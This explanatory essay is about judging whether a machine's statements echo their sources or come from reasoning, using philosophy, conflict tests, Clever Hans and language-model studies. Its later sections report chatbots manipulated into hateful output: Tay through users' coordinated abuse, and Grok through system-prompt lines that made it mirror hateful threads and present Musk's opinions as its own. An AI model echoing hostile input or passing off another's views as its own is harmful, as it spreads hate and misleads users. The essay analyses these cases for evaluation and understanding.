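# Telling a machine that echoes from one that reasons, and how to interpret what each says

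## Echo, report and assertion: what has to be told apart

A robot with a microphone and a camera stands in the lobby of an office building. A passer-by remarks that the lift is broken, and a few seconds later the robot says "the lift is broken". The sentence may well be true, but several different processes could have produced it, and the words alone don't show which one did. Anyone who wants to use a machine's statement as evidence has to tell those processes apart. This is harder with the language models behind chatbots, because they were trained on far more text than one passer-by could say.

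The robot may be echoing. An echo is an output that depends on someone else's words and would change with them even if the facts stayed the same. If the passer-by had said "the lift is working", an echoing robot would have said that instead.

The system may be reporting. A report is an output that depends on the state of affairs it describes, whether or not the system understands it. Perhaps the camera picks up the dark display above the lift doors, and a few lines of code output the sentence whenever the display is dark, regardless of the passer-by.

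Or the robot may be asserting something it has reasoned about. An assertion is a statement that the speaker puts forward as true and can be held to account for. Others can ask how it knows, and complain if it was wrong. Reasoning is reaching an answer through intermediate steps that the answer depends on, so that changing the premises changes the answer. The robot might have registered that the display has shown the third floor for twenty minutes while people pressed the button and gave up, and concluded that the lift is out of order. If it reasoned this way, it should drop that conclusion when someone says that movers are holding the lift on the third floor.

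Assertion and reasoning often go together, but neither requires the other. Someone who glances at an out-of-order sign and says "the lift is broken" asserts it without working anything out. Someone who passes on gossip in her own voice both echoes it and asserts it, and her listeners will blame her if it is false.

### The parrot that says "that's red"

Philosophers have long discussed the gap between reporting and understanding. In "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956), the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars asked what it takes for the words "This is green" to express knowledge. His first condition is that the speaker reliably says them when looking at something green in normal conditions. A listener can then infer that something green is there, much as one reads a temperature off an instrument, and this gives the words a kind of authority. An account that stopped here would resemble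 what the philosopher H. H. Price had called the "thermometer view". Sellars's second condition, which he considered the decisive hurdle, is that the speaker recognises that authority. She has to know that her saying "This is green" is a sign of green things in good light, so she needs the concept of green, the concept of saying so, and some idea of what good light is, all of which a thermometer lacks.

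Brandom, in *The Centrality of Sellars' Two-Ply Account of Observation*, replaces the thermometer with a parrot trained to respond to red things by uttering "That's red" in just the circumstances where a human observer would. The parrot and the human share a reliable disposition to respond differently to different things, but even a lump of iron has one, since it rusts in some surroundings and not in others. The parrot doesn't grasp how "red" connects with other words. It does not treat red as entailing coloured, following from scarlet, or excluding green. People who hear the noise can draw conclusions from it, so it means something to them but nothing to the parrot. Wanderer (2008), in *Parrots*, notes that John Locke began his discussion of language with the same contrast between human and parrot talk.

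In the vocabulary used here, the parrot reports but does not assert. (Sellars and Brandom often use "report" in a more demanding sense that includes understanding.) Brandom holds that an assertion must be a move in what he calls, after Sellars, the game of giving and asking for reasons. The speaker takes on a commitment, which can serve as a reason for further claims and may itself need reasons. In Brandom's example, a two-year-old comes into the living room and says "The house is on fire", and the adults will not generally take him to have claimed anything. If a five-year-old says it, they may well ask how she knows and what they should do, which treats her as answerable for the claim. There is no sharp point at which a child becomes good enough at this, and Brandom compares it to the age at which a signature binds someone to thirty years of payments to a bank, which a community has to decide.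 *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) applies the same account to language models and concludes that they generate candidate moves whose standing humans determine. Philosophers dispute whether a chatbot's sentence asserts anything.

Brandom takes from Sellars a further case that applies to machines with sensors. John works in a tie shop and can tell green ties from blue ones. When the shop installs electric lighting, he finds that ties he calls green under the lamps often turn out to be blue in daylight, so he learns to say "it looks green". He is still disposed to call the tie green, but he no longer endorses the claim, because he knows the lamps can mislead him. The trained parrot would go on saying "green". A robot that could reason about its own camera should, like John, retreat from "the lift is broken" to "the lift looks broken" on learning that there is dirt on the lens. This would be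 fairly good evidence of reasoning in a simple robot, but weaker evidence in a language model, because the cautious phrase might come from text in which people with dirty lenses speak cautiously.

### Where a language model's words come from

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The system picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text. If X is the input and the answer consists of tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

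P(answer | X) = P(y₁ | X) × P(y₂ | X, y₁) × P(y₃ | X, y₁, y₂) × …

In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) use this product, adjusted for the length of the answer, to measure how certain a vision-language model is. For these models, X contains an image as well as text. Everything the model says thus depends on X, on what it has said so far, and on the numbers inside the model that turn these into probabilities.

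Those internal numbers come from training, in which developers adjust them until the model predicts a very large body of text well. Someone else's words can therefore reach the output from either a nearby source or training text. A nearby source is speech or text in the system's present input, such as a user's message, a web page or another agent's post. Training text is the text the model learned from, which it no longer has before it when it answers. If the lobby robot runs on a language model, the passer-by is a nearby source. But the robot might also say "broken" because the lifts people write about are so often broken, in which case neither the passer-by nor the camera would have had much influence on the answer.

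*That's Deprecated!* (2025) describes a simple way to separate what a model learned in training from what it takes from the prompt. The method splits the prompt into a question and background material. The model first answers the question alone, which shows what it has from training. The tester then adds background that contradicts this answer and checks whether the new answer follows the background or the training. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists this conflict between background and training as one of three kinds that researchers distinguish. In the other two, passages in the input can contradict each other, and a model's training can leave it with different answers to different phrasings of the same question.

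Nearby text usually has a strong influence on a model's answer. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of the five models followed a single contradicting passage in roughly 94 to 100% of cases when nothing in the prompt called up the trained answer. Even an irrelevant passage can displace that answer. The same work cites an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which a model that can name a film's director sees an unrelated text, for instance about medieval poetry, before the question. Across six models, the trained answer disappeared in over 60% of such cases. Training text can still affect the answer, however. *Task Matters* (2025) found that models did worse when a task required answers that contradicted what they had learned, even though the instructions told them to rely on the passage. A single answer can therefore draw on both the prompt and the training text.

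### The conflict test

When a passer-by says the lift is broken and it is, a machine's output would be the same whether it was echoing the passer-by or reporting the lift's condition. A conflict test distinguishes the two by using a case where the suspected source contradicts the facts and checking which the output follows.

To see how much this matters, suppose, with invented numbers, that an echoing robot repeats what it heard 95% of the time, an observing robot states the truth 90% of the time, and each can say only "broken" or "it works". The passer-by has said "broken". The last column gives the likelihood ratio, the factor by which to multiply the odds that the robot is an observer after hearing its answer.

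| State of the lift | Robot's answer | Chance if observing | Chance if echoing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken | "broken" | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Broken | "it works" | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2 |
| Working | "it works" | 0.90 | 0.05 | 18 |
| Working | "broken" | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.11 |

When hearsay and fact agree, the answer "broken" barely helps us distinguish an echo from an observer. Ten such answers in a row would shift even odds to only about 1.7 to 1 in favour of an echo. When the robot heard "broken" but the lift works, the answer "it works" is 0.90/0.05 = 18 times as likely from an observer as from an echo. From even odds, one such trial gives a probability of 18/19, or about 95%, that the robot is observing. Two trials give 324/325, or 99.7%, but only if they are independent. A second trial five minutes later, with the same reflection on the same display, may largely repeat the first.

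A third robot might say "it works" whatever it hears or sees, and it would also pass both trials. Running the conflict in both directions would expose it, because in some trials the passer-by would say "it works" while the lift stands broken. Basavaraj and Chandel (2026), in *The Illusion of Grounding*, tested four small open vision-language models this way. They paired each item in which the picture showed A and a document claimed B with another in which the picture showed B and the document claimed A. In 28 to 41% of the pairs, depending on the model, the model named the same thing both times, so it was following neither the picture nor the document. A test in one direction could not have revealed this.

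The conflict test separates real models that look much alike when their sources agree. Deng and colleagues asked ten vision-language models questions about images, gave them false descriptions of those images, and warned them that the text might contain errors. They counted only answers that matched either the image or the text. On everyday photographs, 83% of these answers from Claude Haiku followed the false text, against 10% from Claude Sonnet, a larger model from the same company. The models date from 2024 and the figures are now out of date, but they show how large a difference the test can reveal.

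*Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) studied models that process video with sound, the closest published case to a robot with a microphone and a camera. When sound and picture disagreed, the models' descriptions followed the picture instead of echoing the sound, even when the instruction was to describe the sound. The intermediate computations still carried information about the sound, and blocking the visual information in the later stages largely brought it back into the answer. Ordinary clips can hide this because their sound and picture match. A lobby robot might therefore contradict the passer-by without having weighed anything, simply because speech has little influence on its answers.

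### A parrot with a camera

If the robot passes the test many times in both directions, that is good evidence that its words depend on the lift, but no evidence that it understands them. A parrot trained on lifts would pass just as well if it had a clear view of the display.

The parrot cannot say what follows from its words or what they exclude, so the examiner has to ask about both. If the lift is broken, how will a visitor in a wheelchair reach the fourth floor? Could the display be dark while the lift runs normally? If the lift worked ten minutes ago and nobody has touched it since, does that count against the claim? It helps to change a premise halfway through and see whether the answers that depend on it change and the others stay the same.

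Language models make this harder than parrots do, because a fluent explanation may itself come from training text. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but failure rates were high in every model and every domain when the models had to classify, produce or edit examples of concepts they had defined correctly. Those models are more than a year old, and newer ones may well do better. Even so, a correct account of what "broken" means is weak evidence that a machine understands the word. Questions that require using the word in an unfamiliar case provide better evidence, though it is unclear how much any questioning from outside can settle.

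### Speakers worth repeating

The conflict test can also wrongly fail a system that reasons well. People constantly repeat what reliable speakers tell them, and they are often right to do so even when it contradicts what they see.

*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), which studies a game in which a model must decide how far to believe a simulated reporter, gives log(q/(1 − q)) as the most that a report from a speaker of reliability q can shift the log-odds. Someone who is right 80% of the time can therefore shift the odds by a factor of at most 4, and someone who is right half the time can't shift them at all. Suppose the robot's camera is right 90% of the time and shows a working lift, which gives odds of 9 to 1 that the lift works. If the passer-by who says "broken" is the building's engineer, who is right 98% of the time, her report gives odds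 of 49 to 1 that it is broken. Starting from even odds, and assuming that her errors and the camera's are independent, the combined odds are 49 to 9 in favour of "broken", or about 84%, so the robot should repeat what she said. If the passer-by is a visitor who is right 60% of the time, the combined odds are 6 to 1 that the lift works, and the robot should contradict him. If he is a prankster who is right only 10% of the time, his report should make the robot more confident that the lift works.

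In a trial with the engineer, a careful reasoner and an echo give the same answer. A tester can separate them by keeping the words fixed and varying the speaker's reliability, because an echo repeats what it is told whether the speaker is the engineer, the visitor or the prankster.

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, tested a version of this on small open models by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. A hint from a professor moved the answers more than one from a friend or the user's dog, which had about the same effect as each other. The researchers also told the models how accurate the source was. With four options, a source that is right 25% of the time is no better than chance, so its hint should change nothing, and a source that is never right should push the answer away from its suggestion. The two models tested this way, from the Qwen and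 Gemma families, still moved substantially towards the hint in both cases. Yet they moved away from an option when the hint said it was *not* the answer. The models seem to have responded to the wording of the hint without inferring that a source that is never right is probably wrong here.

Other results are more favourable to the models. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave 15 model configurations the same new information either as something the model had learned or with the words "Someone said that" in front. In 13 of them, including versions of GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the hearsay wording moved the stated probability 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points less. Jhang had no standard for how large the discount should be, so the result shows only that the difference was in the sensible direction. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) tested a subtler cue, in which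 an informant with a good record of forecasts credited either a measuring post or a spirit. Every model gave the informant less weight on natural matters when the credit went to the spirit, even though the record was identical.

It is possible to go further and separate how strong a source's evidence is from how heavily a model weights it. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave four open models 2,765 questions on which a passage and an image supported different answers, then blurred the images and scrambled the passages by degrees. They describe the result with one equation:

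s = β_T e_T + β_V e_V + π₀

Here s is the log-odds of the text's answer against the image's answer, and π₀ is the model's leaning before it sees either source. The terms e_T and e_V are the shifts that the text and the image produce when shown alone, and the two β are the weights the model gives those shifts when it sees both sources. An ideal reasoner with independent sources would give both shifts a weight of 1. The researchers fitted the weights on cases where at most one source was degraded, then used them to predict the cases where both were. The equation accounted for 80 to 86% of the variation in three of the models and 69% in the fourth. A rule that the model follows whichever source is more decisive did much worse, so the models seem to blend their sources rather than switch between them.

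So a model may repeat a text because the text carries more evidence, even if the model doesn't give text extra weight. On clean inputs, the passages carried 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the images, which is unsurprising, since a passage states the answer and an image has to be interpreted. Two of the models gave the image more weight than the text, and one of these, Qwen3.5, still leaned towards the text on real-world scenes. Barua and colleagues think the difference in evidence explains much of the "blind faith in text" that Deng and colleagues reported. The experiments used fairly small models, and the fit doesn't show whether the weights are the right ones.

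Echo and reasoning are therefore matters of degree, and a single reply can contain both. *What Kinds of Conversations Can You Have With a Parrot?* (Mawhorter, 2026), an essay hostile to the AI industry, describes another parrot, which may know what "cracker" refers to and answer accordingly, then a minute later recite investment advice that it doesn't connect with any stock or bank account. Mawhorter argues that a language model's conversation may mix the two with little to mark where one ends and the other begins. The lobby robot could take "broken" from the passer-by, lower its confidence because the display is lit, and finish with an apology learned from training text. It makes more sense to ask how much each part of such a reply would change if the passer-by had said something else, the lift had been in a different state, or the passer-by had been someone with a worse record.

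## What outside observation can settle: Clever Hans and the lookup machine

In the summer of 1904, visitors to a courtyard in Berlin could question a horse named Hans. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, had spent four years teaching him with wooden pins, a counting frame and a chart of letters. Hans answered by tapping his right forefoot, and he seemed able to do sums, read, name musical notes and give the day of the week for a date. Many people suspected a trick, but Hans also answered strangers when von Osten was away. In September, thirteen men, including a circus manager who knew how trainers signal to their animals, watched the horse over two days and saw no signals. Like the lobby robot's remark about the lift, Hans's answers were often right, but their accuracy did not show where they came from.

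### Trials in which nobody knew the answer

The psychologist Carl Stumpf, a member of that commission, began a longer investigation in October. Oskar Pfungst (1911) describes the experiments he ran for Stumpf in *Clever Hans*, the English edition of his 1907 German book. If Hans worked out his answers, it should not matter whether the questioner knew them. In the first experiment, Pfungst therefore showed the horse number cards that nobody else present could see. He alternated these trials with others in which the questioner had seen the card, so that a defender of the horse could not blame a run of failures on tiredness.

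To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so neither man knew the sum. They then repeated each problem, this time knowing the answer.

| Task | Correct when the questioner knew | Correct when the questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number | 98% of 42 trials | 8% of 49 trials |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

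In one run, von Osten himself asked the questions. When von Osten had not seen the number, Hans tapped 14 for 8, 17 for 10 and 9 for 3. Once von Osten had seen each number, Hans tapped it correctly.

So Hans depended on something supplied by a questioner who knew the answer. He did just as well when nobody spoke the question, so the spoken words were not what he needed. To test whether he needed to see the questioner, Pfungst fitted him with large blinders. The questioner first stood where Hans could hear but not see him, then stepped into view and asked again. Hans tore at his lines trying to see the questioner, and in 11 trials the observers could not tell whether he had succeeded. He got 2 of 35 answers right (about 6%) when he certainly could not see the questioner, and 89% of 56 right when he could. He wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort does not explain the difference.

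### What Hans was reading

Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, people bent forward a little to watch the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap when he saw this. When the count reached the number they expected, they relaxed, their heads jerked slightly upwards, and Hans stopped. Pfungst estimated from later laboratory measurements that von Osten's jerk was no more than a fifth of a millimetre, though the brim of his hat magnified it. The questioners did not know they were making these movements, and Pfungst himself got correct answers from Hans before he had discovered the upward jerk.

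Once Pfungst knew the signal, he could make it disagree with the correct answer. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but stayed bent forward until the 14th tap, and Hans answered 14. He asked for 13, stayed bent until the 20th tap, and got 20. Twenty-six trials of this kind gave similar results. These were in effect conflict tests, and the answers followed the questioner's posture. Hans would also start tapping without a question when Pfungst stooped to write a note.

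The questioner's movements also caused several details of the tapping that admirers had taken for signs of thought. Hans tapped faster the further a questioner bent forward, and von Osten bent further for large numbers, so Hans seemed to know when he had a long way to go. At other times he lifted his foot for one tap too many and then put it back, as though he had changed his mind. This happened when the questioner's upward jerk came slightly late.

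Pfungst then played the horse's role himself at the Psychological Institute. A volunteer stood at his right and concentrated on a number, and Pfungst tapped with his hand until he thought he saw the final movement. He tried this with twenty-five people, none of whom knew the purpose, and all but two made the same involuntary movements. With the better subjects, he could tell whether someone adding up to five had thought of 3 + 2 or 2 + 3.

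Unlike the horse, Pfungst could also write down what he had seen and compare it with the questioner's notes. Once he stopped at 3 because he had noticed a slight jerk. The questioner had been thinking of 4, but had independently noted feeling so tense that it was impossible to get beyond 3. Pfungst also attached levers to the heads of four subjects to trace their movements, enlarged, on smoked paper. The jerks averaged about a millimetre, and he reacted to them in about 0.3 seconds, the same reaction time he estimated for Hans. The laboratory work shows that people make these movements even without a horse to encourage them, and that someone who can read them can give the right answer without knowing the question.

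Hans's real skill was therefore seeing small movements, and Pfungst judged him far better at it than the average person. Von Osten had rewarded correct answers with bread and carrots, so Hans had learnt to watch the questioner to get them. His taps were fairly good evidence of the number the questioner expected, but useless as evidence about sums. He was echoing the questioner's movements, much as the lobby robot might echo a passer-by's words.

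### Answers prepared in advance

The blind trial settled the question about Hans because he failed it. A pass would have been harder to interpret. Pfungst held that a correct answer under those conditions "could be the result of a rational process only", but a horse that had memorised the answers would also have passed.

Stumpf was aware of this possibility. In an account of von Osten's teaching, printed at the back of Pfungst's book, he counted 45 ways of adding two numbers to make no more than ten, and noted that a teacher could have drilled each of them separately. Longer sums with larger numbers would be too numerous to drill. For instance, about 3.9 million sums of four whole numbers total 100 or less, and drilling one a minute for eight hours a day would take more than 22 years. A horse that could do any of these on request, with nobody present who knew the answer, would need more than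 a memory for drilled sums.

In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. He remarked that examiners already use a version of it, the oral examination, to find out whether someone understands a thing or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, a candidate has written a sonnet that compares someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether a spring day would do as well, and the candidate replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests a winter's day, which would scan, and the candidate replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. The method works because someone who has memorised a text has rarely memorised replies to every question about it.

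In 1981 the American philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined a machine that takes its replies from a list of conversations. A large team of programmers lists every conversation that people could type in an hour and keeps those in which everything one party says is sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine searches the list for conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. Follow-up questions don't help the judge, because the list contains them too. Yet Block thinks the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of everything clever it says, including any puns.

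Block was attacking the view that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. If his machine has that capacity but no intelligence, the view is false, and it matters how a system produces its words as well as which words it produces. His machine also shows a problem with using questions alone to test for reasoning as defined here. If the judge changes a premise, the answer changes appropriately, because the list has an entry for the changed question. But the machine takes no intermediate steps from the premise to the answer, and a judge who can only ask questions can't see that.

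### How large the list would have to be

Such a list would be absurdly long. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, the number of possible sequences of 1,000 words, which is a fairly short conversation, is

20,000¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴³⁰¹

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. If each sequence on the list took one atom, there would be enough atoms to list every sequence of 18 words but not every sequence of 19. Each further word makes the list 20,000 times longer, so a million more universes would extend the sequences by only about one word.

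Most of these sequences are gibberish, so the programmers could leave them out. Block used a smaller figure. He assumed, arbitrarily, as he admitted, that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's test takes about a hundred of them, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. He also noted that the programmers could save space by arranging the list as a tree, with one stored reply to each thing the judge might say at each point. The number of entries would then depend only on the judge's fifty sentences, which reduces it to about 10⁷⁵⁰. Even so, by the judge's sixth sentence the tree would need more entries than there are atoms.

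In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Stuart Shieber asked how long a test a memorising machine could pass under the laws of physics. Such a machine stores a response to every possible exchange up to a fixed length. An earlier version of his calculation relied on the age of the universe, and the later one also considers communication time. The machine has to fetch its reply while the judge waits, and no signal travels faster than light, so a reply stored a light year away would arrive too late. This shortens the limit and lets Shieber drop his one remaining contingent assumption. In a blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), he puts the limit at a few seconds at most, which he considers too short to be a Turing test, and says that he assumes only the laws of physics.

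Block had already answered the objection from size in his original paper. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, so the machine only had to be logically possible, whether or not anyone could build it. He added that it might even be physically possible if matter is infinitely divisible, because its tapes could then fit into a space the size of a head. Infinite divisibility would undo Shieber's calculation, which depends on how much information a region of space can hold, but Block claimed only that it had not been ruled out.

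Block's more practical suggestion was to make the task smaller by using Basic English, a simplified form of the language with only 850 words. But 850 words still allow about 10²⁹²⁹ sequences of 1,000 words, and even the possible 28-word sequences outnumber the atoms in the observable universe. Block also proposed combining a smaller list with tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist by turning people's remarks back into questions. People misread sentences, ramble and get bored in long tests, so a machine could do as well as most of them without always replying perfectly. He conceded that such tricks only postpone the point at which the list becomes too large.

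Another critic, Drew McDermott (2014), questions in *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* whether the machine would be as stupid as Block supposes. He insists that the table must be exhaustive, and that no thinking beings may fill it by acting out the replies. Programmers could instead generate it automatically from a computer model of a human mind, if cognitive science ever produces one. McDermott argues that we could not then dismiss out of hand the possibility that the table was intelligent. This challenges Block's conclusion about intelligence, but it doesn't make the table any easier to build.

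For anyone testing an actual machine, Shieber's argument matters more than Block's reply to it. Block is right that sensible conversation doesn't logically guarantee reasoning, but the tester wants to know whether this machine could have got through the conversation using only stored replies. No machine made of ordinary matter could store every reply needed for a long and unpredictable conversation, so the tester can rule this out without examining the inside of the machine.

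The size argument helps less with a system that stores many answers and uses other methods for the rest, as Block's hybrid would. A language model's training text may include the examiner's question, or one very like it, so the test is useful only to the extent that its questions are new. Ruling out a complete list also doesn't show what the machine does instead. Block describes a computer that calculates the paths of all the particles in a philosopher's body and so types what the philosopher would type. It could run for a decade on the same equations without needing a longer list. Block thinks it would be computing trajectories and not doing philosophy, but that verdict is much less obvious than the one about the list.

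### A relay needs no list

A machine that passes on someone else's answers doesn't have to store them. Block mentions a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies as long as an intelligent person is at the other end. He also describes Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once, going second against one and first against the other. Jones copies the first grandmaster's opening move on the second board, waits for the reply, and copies that back on the first. He seems to play brilliantly on both boards, and longer games or stranger positions would not expose him, because a grandmaster always deals with them. The size argument doesn't rule out this method, because it limits what a machine can store, and Jones has to remember only one move at a time.

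A tester can expose Jones by making him move first in both games, so that he has nothing to copy. Pfungst did much the same to Hans. He cut the horse off from the answers by using questioners who did not know them, and again by blocking his view. New questions alone would not have exposed Hans, since he could "solve" any problem that the person in front of him could. Someone testing a machine therefore needs questions that nobody could have prepared for, and also has to make sure that nobody is supplying the answers during the test.

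The second precaution is harder than it sounds, and several people who tested Hans wrongly thought they had cut off the source. Von Osten first provided blinders that were too small. In 25 trials with them, the observers were sure that Hans could not see the questioner, and he got 24% right. In another 39, they could not tell whether he could see, and he got 72% right. Anyone who, like von Osten, counted all 64 as trials without sight would have found about 53% correct and concluded that Hans did not need to see.

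Keeping the answer from the questioner was not always enough either. A zoologist named Schillings asked Hans for numbers that only a companion had in mind, and Hans tapped them correctly. Pfungst worked out that Schillings had started the tapping by bending forward and that his companion had stopped it by moving his head. In Pfungst's own calendar trials, Hans gave the right weekday for 4 of 14 dates when the questioner had not worked out the answer. The horse's keeper, who had been standing nearby, confirmed that he had known those four weekdays. Pfungst concluded that nobody present should know the answer. For a machine connected to a network, the tester would have to extend that rule to every person and text the machine can reach while it answers.

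## Bots that repeated those around them: Tay, Grok and Moltbook

Pfungst could send everyone who knew the answer out of the courtyard, but nobody can isolate a bot on a social network that way, because anyone can write to it at any time. When such a bot posts something shocking, observers have to work out the source afterwards from the posts and whatever the operator chooses to explain.

### Tay: dictated posts and composed ones

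On 23 March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot meant to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. Within a day it was posting racist messages, praising Hitler and denying the Holocaust. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, the account had tweeted more than 96,000 times when Microsoft suspended it. Much of the press said the bot's character had changed. Motherboard wrote that Tay had turned into a "racist, Holocaust-denying, Hitler-loving AI", and Business Insider called it a "genocidal racist" in the headline of *Microsoft says it faces 'difficult' challenges in AI design*.

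Users probably dictated some of these posts. Accounts of the episode often mention a "repeat after me" function, which let users have Tay post whatever they wrote. A post made this way is a pure echo, so we can learn almost nothing about Tay from it.

Tay could also compose posts, and the source of those posts is harder to establish. Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that Microsoft had trained Tay on anonymised public data, and that Tay would record its conversations to tailor its speech to particular people. So a sentence that nobody had dictated might still have come from something users had told it earlier, or from its training text.

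The public record doesn't show how many posts were of each kind. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* says that within hours the account "began parroting and ultimately generating" offensive conversations, which suggests that both kinds occurred. A Microsoft spokesperson first blamed users who had abused Tay's "commenting skills". The next day, Peter Lee, who headed Microsoft Research, wrote in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016) that a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability that the company had overlooked despite its filters and user studies. Lee did not name the vulnerability or mention "repeat after me". The vulnerability could have been that function, the way Tay used its recorded conversations, or both.

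With the full logs, Microsoft could separate the two kinds of post. It could identify the dictated ones by comparing each post with the message it answered, and test the rest by rerunning Tay without the recorded conversations to see which posts no longer appeared.

Lee's apology offers one rough comparison, with XiaoIce, a similar chatbot that Microsoft already ran in China for some 40 million users. Motherboard notes that XiaoIce never met the kind of abuse Tay did. The two bots behaved differently among different people, as we would expect if Tay's posts depended on its users. But this is weak evidence, because the bots also differed in language and platform, and perhaps in their filters.

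The dictated posts may not even have reflected the users' views. Someone who dictates a hateful sentence to a chatbot may believe it, or may only want to see a large company's product repeat it.

### Grok and the posts above it

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X through the account @grok. On 8 July 2025 it posted a series of antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

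Some suspected Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a chatbot before any conversation starts. Musk had complained for weeks that Grok was "parroting legacy media", PolitiFact reported, and xAI had just changed the prompt to tell Grok to assume that the media's viewpoints were biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Others suspected the model itself. Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* quotes the computer scientist Talia Ringer, who thought that xAI had probably begun quietly releasing its next model, Grok 4, and that a proper fix would probably require retraining.

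xAI's own explanation, published on 12 July, pointed to the people Grok was answering. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, according to the text in The Post Millennial, an update had accidentally brought back a set of discarded instructions. They stayed active for 16 hours. To find out which lines mattered, xAI ran what engineers call ablations, in which they remove one part of a system at a time and see whether the behaviour stops.

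The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced the three lines that xAI blamed. One told Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Another read: "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The third told it to reply like a human, be engaging and not repeat information already in the post. Willison also quotes the rest of the statement, in which xAI said the lines had made Grok prioritize earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, and reinforce whatever leanings users had brought to it.

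Together, the second and third lines instructed Grok to match a post's tone without repeating its content, which is an unusual kind of echo. Comparing texts would expose a post that someone had dictated to Tay, but it could miss a reply that copied only a thread's tone. A better test keeps the question fixed and changes the posts above it. If Grok is hostile below a hostile thread and polite below a polite one, it is echoing their tone, even if it uses none of their words.

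Ablations are good evidence because they change the suspected cause instead of just noting a resemblance. But xAI gave only its conclusion, without figures, and it had an interest in blaming a few stray lines. It also said, in a statement quoted by Wccftech, that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". The tests could not establish that. If Grok behaved well once the lines were gone, the lines were necessary, but they may not have been sufficient. The thread supplied an attitude, but the model must already have learned how to write in praise of Hitler. Giving the same lines and threads to a different model would show how much depended on Grok's training.

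If xAI's account is right, Grok took the attitude in its posts from users, as xAI had instructed it to. It would have written something else in a different thread, so the posts did not state a settled view of its own.

The explanation appeared under the name @grok. Willison attributed it to that account, "presumably trying to explain Mecha-Hitler". The Post Millennial first reported that the chatbot had released an update, then credited the Grok team. Employees probably wrote it, since it uses "we" and describes an investigation. But the same account had published both the machine's posts and the company's apology for them, so readers had to guess the author from the content.

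### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July, and users soon noticed something else. As the news article *Grok will no longer call itself Hitler* describes, people who asked Grok for its opinion on Israel and Palestine, immigration or abortion found that it first searched for what Musk had said.

A search is better evidence of a source than a resemblance between two texts, because it shows that the model looked for Musk's words before it answered. To check whether the answer followed those words, a tester could give Grok invented search results in which Musk takes the opposite side, as in a conflict test. If Grok's answer also changed sides, Grok would be presenting Musk's opinion as its own.

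Looking up what someone thinks is sometimes reasonable. Musk's posts are excellent evidence of what the owner of xAI believes, but they are hardly evidence about abortion. People who asked for Grok's view and got Musk's would have been misled about whose view it was, even if they agreed with it.

xAI responded with a new instruction. Grok's answers were to come from its "independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". The mention of past Grok is sensible, because a bot that can search the web can find its own old posts, and news about them, and repeat those too. But the instruction also asks for "your own reasoned perspective", which makes it a nearby source in its own right. If Grok now says that it reached a view independently, it may be saying so because its system prompt asks for independence. Swapping the search results would still be the way to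 find out.

### Moltbook: who wrote the posts

Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit, opened in late January 2026 for AI agents. These are programs that run a language model in a loop and let it read, post and use other software. Within days, agents seemed to be debating their own consciousness, declaring humanity obsolete and founding a religion called Crustafarianism, whose first post included the line "63 Prophet seats remain". Musk called these "the very early stages of the singularity" (quoted in Li, 2026, *The Moltbook Illusion*).

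People could post on Moltbook too. Li summarises the first investigations. The security company Wiz found that the site's database was open to anyone, and that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed. The news site 404 Media found that the open database let people post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on Moltbook.

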